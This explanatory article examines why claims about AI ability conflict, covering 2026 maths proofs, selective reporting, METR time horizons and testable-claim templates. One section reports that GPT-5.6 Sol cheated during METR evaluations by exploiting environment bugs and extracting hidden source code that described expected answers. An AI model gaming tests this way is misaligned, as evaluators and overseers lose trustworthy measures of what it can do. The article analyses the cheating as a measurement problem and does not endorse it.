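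| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Outside experts confirmed the Lean proof; no person fully understands it yet | Internal version of Claude | Alpöge steered the approach; he credits Claude with the crucial steps |

### What the human did

Lean doesn't record who had which idea, so the last column of the table depends on what people report. For the Riemann proof, the only account is Alpöge's own. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. He says Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert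 on Claude's part of the argument and that his description of it may be wrong.

This account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, but he is candid about what he doesn't understand. It supports the claim that an expert and an internal version of Claude proved the hypothesis together. It doesn't support "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis", and still less the claim that a subscriber could have done it with the public version. The difference also matters to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof. The institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, because its rules predate such systems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

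The Navier–Stokes result is even harder to attribute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denied it, and nobody can settle the dispute by examining the proof.

Better records would help outsiders judge these claims. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, labelled every paragraph of a paper as written by a person or by AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* says that this takes a lot of time and that human and AI contributions can't always be clearly separated. Even so, a transcript would show whether the user supplied the key idea or only typed "continue".

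### Why selected successes don't give a success rate

By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science found by an internal version of Astra. All were on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results". Willison pointed out that the company hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success.

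Ten solutions could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. The success rate would be 100% in one case and 1% in the other, and the published proofs would look the same. The cost per solution depends on the missing number too. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a solution is

c / p

Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. If each attempt cost $2,000 and 10% of attempts succeeded, the real cost would be $20,000 per solution. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's wording, which could also mean $2,000 for all ten problems together. That would make the cost ten times lower.

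The success rate for the October manuscripts can be roughly estimated, because Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model worked on thousands of questions. Results on 372 of them would be a rate of about 19% if there were 2,000 questions and about 4% if there were 9,000. Both figures assume that all 372 results are correct and that partial solutions count. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would let mathematicians see whether the model failed on harder questions or just on different ones.

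The questions are so specific that some mathematicians also suspect the model posed many of them itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, a full list of attempts would only give the success rate on problems that the model picked, and the model might do much worse on a problem that a mathematician brings to it.

A better way to measure success is to choose the problems beforehand and publish every attempt. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but readers know how many the model attempted.

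The amount of computing also matters. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent. The average result in the October release took far less computing, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, so a subscriber with a similar model could plausibly attempt something like it. But that average is for the published results and may not include failed attempts.

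People also make general claims about AI from a single success. After the Riemann announcement, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while no AI can yet drive by itself everywhere, as NDTV (2026) reports. His example is a good objection to Musk's claim of superintelligence, but it has no bearing on the proof.

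### How long outsiders have to wait

In the clearest case from 2026, outsiders did not wait long for a comparable public model. OpenAI's ten results were public by 1 August, and the company released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, on 3 September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) linked the released model to new results on open problems. By 27 November, people could use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a $20 plan. OpenAI's Noam Brown advertised it as surpassing "top human intelligence in some domains", a claim buyers could test on their own problems.

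One to four months is therefore a reasonable guess for a model that the company is already preparing for release. It is probably too short as an average for all unreleased models, because it leaves out those still waiting. The model that produced the Navier–Stokes result and the October manuscripts was still not public on 29 November, almost twelve weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement on 8 September. Counting from the announcement also understates the wait, since the company has the model earlier. OpenAI, for example, had its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis for ten days before the public heard of it.

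A public release may not let outsiders fully check a claim about an internal model, even if the two share a name. The public Astra may differ from the internal version in its training, safeguards or thinking time, as Google's Deep Think did from the Olympiad system. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi makes the related point that publishing a proof doesn't give other researchers equal access to the tools that produced it.

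Some models are never released. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reported in October. Unless the company later releases the model or gives outside testers access, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun its tests.

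## Explaining why two observations disagree

Two people can give opposite accounts of AI and both be right, because they used different models, asked different things or expected different results. A reader can find out why they disagree by comparing their observations on four points.

| Compare | What to find out | How to test whether it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Which version answered, and when | Put both people's questions to the same version |
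| Settings | Reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts | Rerun one person's question with the other's settings |
| Task | The exact question or job | Swap the questions |
| Standard of success | What each person counted as a good answer | Have both people mark the same answers |

It's best to change one thing at a time, because someone who changes both the model and the question can't tell which change improved the answer. Each version also needs several runs, since a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. If two people still disagree when all four points match, the disagreement is real. Often nobody can rerun the original observations, so published results have to fill the gaps.

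### Two statistics exams

In early 2024, a free ChatGPT user could have complained that it struggled with school statistics, while a subscriber reported that it had passed a graduate exam. Scores in *Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom* (McGee and Sadler, 2024) explain how. The two statisticians, from Southern Methodist University, gave four exams to GPT-3.5, which was free at the time, and GPT-4, which cost $20 a month. The exams ranged in difficulty from a high-school test from the Arkansas Council of Teachers of Mathematics to an exam for first-year PhD students. McGee and Sadler used the same settings throughout, pasting in one question at a time and marking the first answer.

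| Model | High-school test | First-year graduate exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, free | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-4, paid | 100% | 82% |

The free user's complaint corresponds to the 64% and the subscriber's report to the 82%. These two scores differ in both model and exam, and the other two make it possible to change one at a time:

Exam first: 64 → 41 → 82 (−23 for the exam, then +41 for the model)

Model first: 64 → 100 → 82 (+36 for the model, then −18 for the exam)

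Whichever change is counted first, the harder exam lowered the score and the better model raised it by more, so the two users' observations are consistent.

Much of the gap between the two models comes from the type of question. GPT-3.5 couldn't read images, and many statistics questions include a chart. Of the 30 questions with images, GPT-4 got 20 right and GPT-3.5 got two. On the other 63, GPT-4 got 88% right and GPT-3.5 got 71%. GPT-4 led by 29 questions overall, and 18 of those came from the questions with images. A free user who typed in only text questions would have seen a much smaller difference.

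The standard for passing also matters. GPT-3.5 failed the high-school test because McGee and Sadler used the traditional pass mark of 70%, but it would have passed at 60%. The "graduate-level pass" is a modest standard because it refers to one exam, which seven students took in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 tied for the third-highest score on that exam, and GPT-3.5 had the second-lowest.

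OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5 by the time the study appeared in December 2024, and McGee and Sadler called their results obsolete. They then tested GPT-4o mini, the free model that replaced GPT-3.5. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (McGee and Sadler, 2025) reports that it scored 72 on the graduate exam, equal to the students' median. The gap between the free and paid models had shrunk from 41 points to 10. The exam had only 16 questions, so 10 points is less than two questions' worth, and the remaining gap could easily be chance.

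The free plan has changed models several times since then, and by December 2026 it accepted images within a limit. So if a free user complains about school statistics today, the complaint needs a different explanation. Rerunning the graduate exam would be a weak test, because its text is public and newer models may have trained on it.

### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, wrote in April 2026 that people's understanding of what AI can do was diverging. One of the two causes he gave was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and still judged AI by it. They had also seen videos of its voice mode failing questions such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. Willison pointed out in response that voice mode still ran on a much older model.

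The other cause is what people use AI for. Karpathy thought even someone paying $200 a month might not notice much progress in search, writing or advice, because the largest gains had come in programming, mathematics and research. Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. A program can check whether code works, but it's much harder to check whether an essay is good. Programming tools also earn more from business customers, so companies put more effort into them. Karpathy expected the people most impressed by AI to be those who pay for the best models and use them for technical work.

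His two groups are free users who ask everyday questions and subscribers who program. They differ in both access and subject, just as the statistics scores differed in both model and exam. To separate the causes, we would also need the opinions of subscribers who only ask everyday questions and free users who program. If access is what matters, subscribers should be impressed whatever they ask, but if subject matters more, the free users who program should be more impressed than the subscribers who ask everyday questions.

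Surveys don't easily separate the effect of a better model from the effect of how people use it, because people who pay for AI also tend to use it differently. In a survey of over 2,000 Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, people whose employer paid for AI were far more likely to use it for work than people on free plans, and those who paid for it themselves were in between. Anyone who simply compared subscribers' opinions with free users' would therefore mistake some of the effect of using AI for work for an effect of the better model.

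Karpathy's account is plausible, and the part about old models fits what is known about voice mode and the free plan. But he based it on the posts he was seeing, not on a study, and his account doesn't show how much of the disagreement each cause explains.

### The Shumer essay

A dispute from two months earlier shows how much of a disagreement differences in access can explain. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company Otherside AI, claimed in a widely read essay that AI threatened any job that involves sitting at a computer. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain words and the AI would write tens of thousands of lines of code, test the app and make decisions that required taste. *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026), a column arguing that the free versions are fine, quotes his claim that judging AI by free ChatGPT is like judging smartphones by a flip phone.

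CNN's report on the dispute, Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, has support for both sides. Eadicicco writes that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork came only with paid plans, so free users hadn't seen the kind of AI that Shumer described. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned intern. James Landay of Stanford saw little difference between them, partly because companies keep moving advanced features to the free plans.

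Some experts doubted that even a paid plan could do what Shumer described. His essay was vague about the model and the app, but he told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was a test project of "medium to high complexity". That mostly identifies the model, but not the settings or the task, and he judged success by his own satisfaction. Paid access can explain why he saw more than a free user did, but not why people with the same access doubted him. Without the app and the instructions he gave, nobody could repeat his observation.

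In 2024, AI researchers accused Shumer of exaggerating the performance of his company's model, and he apologised. This is a good reason to ask for the app, though it doesn't show that the essay was wrong.

The sceptics' evidence also has a weakness. CNN cites a study that found developers took 19% longer to do their work when they used AI, but the study used tools from early 2025, so it can't show what GPT-5.3 Codex could do a year later. Landay's objection doesn't depend on the date of the tools. He argued that programming suits AI because a machine can test whether the code works, and that many people's jobs aren't structured this way. Landay could accept everything Shumer wrote about the app, but the two disagree about what it implies for other jobs.

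### What the public has in mind

Much of the public has little experience of any version. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, of whom 51% didn't use chatbots. When asked which technology they first associate with AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Two people answering a poll question about "AI" may therefore be thinking of different kinds of machine.

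In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI thinks better or worse than various kinds of people. The table gives the share who chose "better" minus the share who chose "worse".

| AI compared with the average | Better minus worse |
|---|---|
| Toddler | +45 |
| Elementary school student | +40 |
| High school student | +27 |
| Person | +4 |
| College professor | +1 |

The public ranks AI against school levels in the expected order. But a difference of 45 points means that at most 72.5% of people chose "better" for the toddler, even if nobody was undecided. More than a quarter of Americans therefore wouldn't say that AI thinks better than a two-year-old. Some of them may believe that machines don't think at all, in which case a stronger model wouldn't change their answer.

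Answers also depended on the type of thinking. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% rated AI above people and 18% below. For creativity, 25% rated it above and 37% below. For every type, people who used AI a lot rated it more highly than those who rarely or never did. This fits the access explanation, but thinking highly of AI could instead lead people to use it more.

Experts and the public also differ, at least about AI's effects. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from 2024 in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This gap doesn't measure disagreement about AI's ability, because an expert who thought AI extremely capable and therefore dangerous would have been among the pessimists.

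### Does a stronger model change people's minds?

One way to test the access explanation is to randomly assign some people a stronger model and then ask everyone what they think of AI in general. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it measured what people thought of the particular model they had used.

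The researchers randomly assigned 162 Americans to one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, a third of them saw a page describing the model they would use, another third saw one describing a stronger model, and the rest saw one describing a weaker model. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

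The actual model's strength affected the quality of people's work, but the description they read had no clear effect on it. Their opinions of the model followed the description much more closely. Before using the model, people who had read that it was stronger than it was rated its intelligence 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that it was weaker rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. Whether they felt the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of their work didn't.

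That last contrast is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. This much noise in the scores could hide a real link between the quality of the work and people's opinion of the model. Saying that a model exceeded expectations already expresses a good opinion of it, so that answer and the person's overall opinion were bound to be related.

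Even so, random assignment makes the effect of the description hard to dismiss. A free user who upgrades after reading that the paid model is a "PhD-level expert" will probably get better work from it but may still be disappointed. Better access should bring people's results closer together, but it may not bring their opinions together as much.

### Rising standards

A person's standard of success can also rise over time, which makes an unchanged model look worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". It uses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

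Their reasoning starts from a simple rule. If the voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and accepts only answers of at least quality r, the vote is "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose two answers deserve scores of 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter who requires at least a 5 will choose the better answer, and one who requires at least a 7 will reject both, even though both voters rank the answers in the same order. If voters' standards rise, "both are bad" votes should become more common while the preferred model stays the same.

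The votes fit this pattern. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Chen and colleagues also found the rise in "both are bad" votes when they followed the same voters over time, and later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones.

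People may have started to ask harder questions. The researchers had difficulty labels for each question but not its text. Adjusting for the labels hardly changed the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions. Voters could have learned to ask trickier questions in ways the labels don't capture, but this would have to explain most of the rise. The direction is more certain than the exact rate, which was 1.10 points a month among the few pairs in the data for at least six months.

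Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the rate at which people rejected both answers showed no progress. Over the same period, the models improved enough that a typical one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start.

The votes can't show why standards rose. The models improved so steadily that anything else that grew over those months would fit the votes as well as the obvious explanation, that people got used to better AI. To help find the cause, Chen and colleagues suggest having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers. The data end in August 2024, so standards may be rising at a different rate now.

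A user who says that a model "got worse" may still be right, because companies do change a model without changing its name. The best check is to save a few old answers and compare them with new answers to the same questions, without knowing which is which. If the old answers don't look better, the user's standard has probably risen.

### Disagreement among people with full access

People who use the same new model at the same time disagree about it. GPT-6.2 Astra disappointed Every's team in November 2026, especially for writing, but other users praised it. Among the reactions thezvi collected, one user said Astra had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another found it excellent at reviewing code but had no plans to build anything with it. Differences in task explain much of this disagreement, which fits Karpathy's view that models improve most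 where a machine can check the answer. We can't tell from these selected comments how common either opinion is.

Other reactions are too vague to compare. One user called the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "the real winner" of the new series and another called it "trash". Neither described a task in any detail, so readers can't tell whether they disagree about the model or used it for different things.

Elon Musk and Yann LeCun argued that month over whether superintelligence had arrived, but they disagreed mostly about the standard for it. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't name a model or give specific evidence. LeCun cited driving and also said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Like Hassabis when he objected to the PhD label, LeCun treated failures at ordinary tasks as evidence against a sweeping label.

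Musk hadn't claimed that robots could match children. The two men were applying the same word to different tasks. Musk considered one extraordinary result enough, while LeCun required a much broader range of abilities. Some of the people whose replies NDTV quotes did question LeCun's facts. One pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, but LeCun had asked for a car that can drive itself everywhere, which is a stricter test.

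Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that a "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, where models had needed specific knowledge and context. He concludes that models will soon be able to automate all of AI research. LeCun's examples suggest otherwise, since billions of hours of driving data haven't yet produced a car that can drive anywhere. Two people could agree on every result so far, and on what "superintelligence" means, and still expect different things from the next model because they disagree about how far success in mathematics carries over to other work.

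## Stating a capability claim so that it can be tested

People who disagree about whether a model is "PhD-level" can often agree on a test if they settle the measure and the conditions before they see the result. The measure comes first because it determines what else the claim must specify, such as a group of people for comparison if the claim is about exam questions, or an estimate of how long the work takes people if it is about long projects.

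### A score against a named group of people

The simplest measure is the share of questions a model gets right minus the share a described group of people gets right on the same questions. If the model gets 78% and a group of PhDs gets 70%, the model leads by 8 percentage points. This measure suits most labels like "high-school level" or "PhD level", since they already compare a model with people.

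Apart from the choice of people, the main problem is that once a model gets nearly everything right, a better model can't increase the lead over them by much. A score on a mixed set of questions also doesn't show which ability produced it. A model might get the same score on science questions by reasoning well or by knowing many facts.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

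METR pays professionals in these fields to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours (√(1 × 4)). Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails, so tasks that produce a score need a pass mark. For research tasks rated at eight hours, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

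METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both readings, with 95% intervals, from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026:

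| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

For Opus 4.6, the two readings imply a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5, and the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 at a 50% success rate but only four minutes more at 80%. A claim that one model can do "tasks twice as long" therefore needs a success rate. Here the intervals also overlap so much that it is uncertain which model has the longer horizon.

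The 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve rather than measured separately. One of the measure's main authors explained in a January post for METR (2026) that a single curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Horizons at higher success rates are even less reliable. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, which isn't credible. According to the same post, measuring a real 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

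A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A second attempt won't necessarily fix half of the failures, because a model can fail the same task every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in METR's tests had no previous knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new hire rather than to an experienced employee.

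The horizon also varies between fields. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In some fields the measure doesn't work, because how long people take to do a task hardly predicts whether a model can do it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

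Even within software, a model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks and the curve fitted to the results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, so a claim should name the version of the test. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success also reduced it, from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve fell more steeply.

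Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

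### How cheating changed one estimate

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different estimates from the same runs, depending on how it scored attempts to cheat. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
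|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and it had already warned that this set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

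METR's usual rule best fits a claim that a model can do a task as instructed. It may still understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Anyone who quotes a horizon for a model that cheats this often should therefore include the scoring rule.

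*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

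### Separate scales for separate abilities

A time horizon puts every task on one scale, while Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). They rate each question from 0 to 5 on demands such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume, which is roughly the amount of material to work through. For each demand, they plot how a model's success rate falls as the level rises. The model's ability on that demand is around the level where the curve falls most steeply, so abilities and tasks share the same scale.

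Stating a capability claim in testable form can reconcile results that seem to contradict each other. A small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad-style problems, it gets 61.8% of the easy half right and 13.3% of the hard half. Someone could use the GSM8K score to argue that language models can reason and the 13.3% to argue that they can't.

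Zhou and colleagues ask how much language models can reason, rather than whether they can. GSM8K requires little reasoning, the easy Olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's ability lies in that range, so a small increase in difficulty causes a large drop in its score. The score of a much weaker or much stronger model might drop by less than 10 points between the easy and hard halves.

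The scales can also show that a test measures something other than what people think. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared 2025 paper, gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and made them harder by adding discs. The models eventually failed, and many people took this as proof that they can't reason. According to Zhou and colleagues, the extra discs mainly add work, while the demands on reasoning stay around the middle of the scale. If so, failing the larger puzzles doesn't show that a model can't reason.

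Their most useful finding for claims about science is that GPQA Diamond's highest demands are on knowledge. Its reasoning demands centre around level 3 and are slightly lower than those of the full GPQA set. A high score on GPQA Diamond is mainly evidence of expert knowledge and of good judgement about which answers to be confident in.

The method depends on good ratings, and GPT-4o produced most of them from written rubrics. Human raters checked a sample and usually agreed with GPT-4o, but they gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. An error like that would credit a model with expert knowledge for answering an easy question. The choice of abilities is also debatable, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture. General readers also can't interpret "level 3 in quantitative reasoning"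 without reading the rubric.

Ability scales are most useful for explaining why two scores differ or predicting how a model will do on a new kind of task.

### A template for the claim

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. The table shows a template for testable claims beside the checklist items that, judging by their titles, correspond to it.

| Part of the claim | What to state | VERSIO-AI items |
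|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Exact identifier and dates of the test | 1, 3 |
| Access tier | Plan or API, and who can use it | 2, 4 |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, including whether reasoning is on | 7, 8 |
| Tools and harness | Search, code, agent software and prompts | 9, 10, 11 |
| Attempts and budget | Tries per task, and limits on time and money | 12 |
| Task sample | Number of tasks, their source and who chose them | none |
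| Comparison group | Which people, or which other model version | 6 |
| Threshold | The score at which the claim is true | none |
| Grader | Who or what marks the answers, and how cheating counts | none |
| Deadline | When the result is due | none |

The fit isn't exact. Item 4, for example, is about choosing a smaller or larger model from the same family, not a subscription plan. The last column has gaps mostly because VERSIO-AI is for reporting a completed test, which needs no deadline, while the template is for a claim that a later result could refute.

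The template has no row for two of the items in VERSIO-AI. Item 5 is to state whether the paper is about the best available models, the models people commonly use or one particular tier. Item 13 is to check that the conclusion matches the evidence. A paper that tests only GPT-5.4 mini and presents the result as what frontier AI can do would fail item 5, even if it described the test perfectly.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the type of models the claim covers, or whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. Their separate specification instead requires at least the version and the test date, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two minimums. I would include the date in either case, because it takes only a few words.

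The template applies to both sides of a comparison. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4o was prompted to work through each question in steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), while the models it was compared with were not. When tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompting for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models had gone without it.

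Two months earlier, Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. The comparison was therefore misleading, but its conclusion may have been right, because Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in use.

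### Rewriting "this model is PhD-level in science"

This version takes "PhD-level" to mean answering exam questions as well as people with PhDs do. "Science" becomes physics, chemistry and biology, with a separate result for each. For an invented Model M, the claim might read:

> In March 2027, Model M (API version 2026-11-15, open to any paying customer) will answer 300 unpublished short-answer questions, 100 each in physics, chemistry and biology. It will use its highest reasoning effort, no web search or other tools, one attempt per question and at most $5 of computing per question. In each subject, ten people with PhDs in it will answer 20 questions each, so that two people answer every question. They will have half an hour per question and no tools. In all three subjects, Model M's percentage of correct answers will be at least as high as the PhD holders'. Examiners from outside the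 company, who don't know which answers are the model's, will mark all the answers and publish the scores by 30 April 2027.

If Model M gets 70% in chemistry and the chemists get 74%, the claim is false, even if the model leads by 20 points in the other two subjects. If the company ran the test again with web search turned on, it would be testing a new claim. A free user's complaint that the model miscounted the mugs in a photograph wouldn't refute the original claim. If the company withdrew this version in February, the original claim would remain untested.

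This threshold is strict, because a model exactly as good as the PhDs would score below them by chance about half the time in each subject. If the three results are independent, it would pass in all three only about one time in eight. If the claim instead allowed the model to score up to 10 points lower than the PhDs, an equally good model would pass in all three about 91% of the time, assuming that it and the PhDs would each get about 75% in the long run. But a model that was really 5 points worse would also pass more than half the time, so a company that wants to persuade sceptics should use the strict version.

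A claim about original research would need a separate test, such as the one by Kirgis and colleagues.

### What 190 out of 198 can show

A score is also only an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. Suppose a model gets 190 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right, or 96.0%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty for a percentage close to 0 or 100. With a proportion p of n questions correct, it is

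(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 190/198 and n = 198, the interval runs from 92.2% to 97.9%, or about 92% to 98%. A rival that gets 193 right has a score well inside that range, so a lead of three questions is a poor reason to rank it higher. Even a perfect 198 wouldn't prove that a model always answers such questions correctly, since its interval starts at 98.1%.

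Small tests give much less certain results. A model that gets 19 out of 20 right has nearly the same percentage, 95%, but its interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many questions.

The interval applies only to similar questions. It treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a large pool of the same kind, but GPQA Diamond isn't quite one, because its questions were selected for difficulty. The interval doesn't account for faulty answer keys or for questions the model saw in training. It also doesn't cover other kinds of task, such as choosing an experiment, and adding another thousand multiple-choice questions wouldn't change that.

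### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Several organisations have tried to define large claims about AI precisely, and the template helps show where they succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

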